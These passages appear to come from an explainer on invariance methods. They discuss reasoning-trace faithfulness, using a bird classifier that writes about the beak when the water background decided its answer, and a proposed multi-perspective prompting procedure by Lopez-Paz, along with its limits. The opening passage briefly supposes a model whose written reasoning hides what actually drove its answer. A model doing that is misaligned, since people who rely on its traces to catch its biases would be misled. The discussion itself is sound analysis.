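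A language model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, might mention that it used the water in the background. This would suggest which feature to alter in a test, and someone could then change the background and see whether the answer changes. But the trace helps only if it is faithful, meaning it describes what produced the answer. A model could write about the beak when the background determined its answer, which would hide the bias.

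Lopez-Paz also sketches a way to look for invariance when a language model answers a question. The model first lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that could change its answer, and these serve as environments. It then answers the question from each perspective, compares the answers and their reasoning, and keeps only what they have in common. If the question is about a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

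Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with this procedure, so its value is unknown. It also depends on the choice of environments, as IRM does, and comparing too many perspectives may leave only an empty answer. Agreement between perspectives may also be weak evidence, because every answer comes from the same model. Different prompts can expose errors that depend on the question's framing, but not errors that run through the model's training data. He suggests that detecting the latter would require other models, retrieved documents or experiments in the world.
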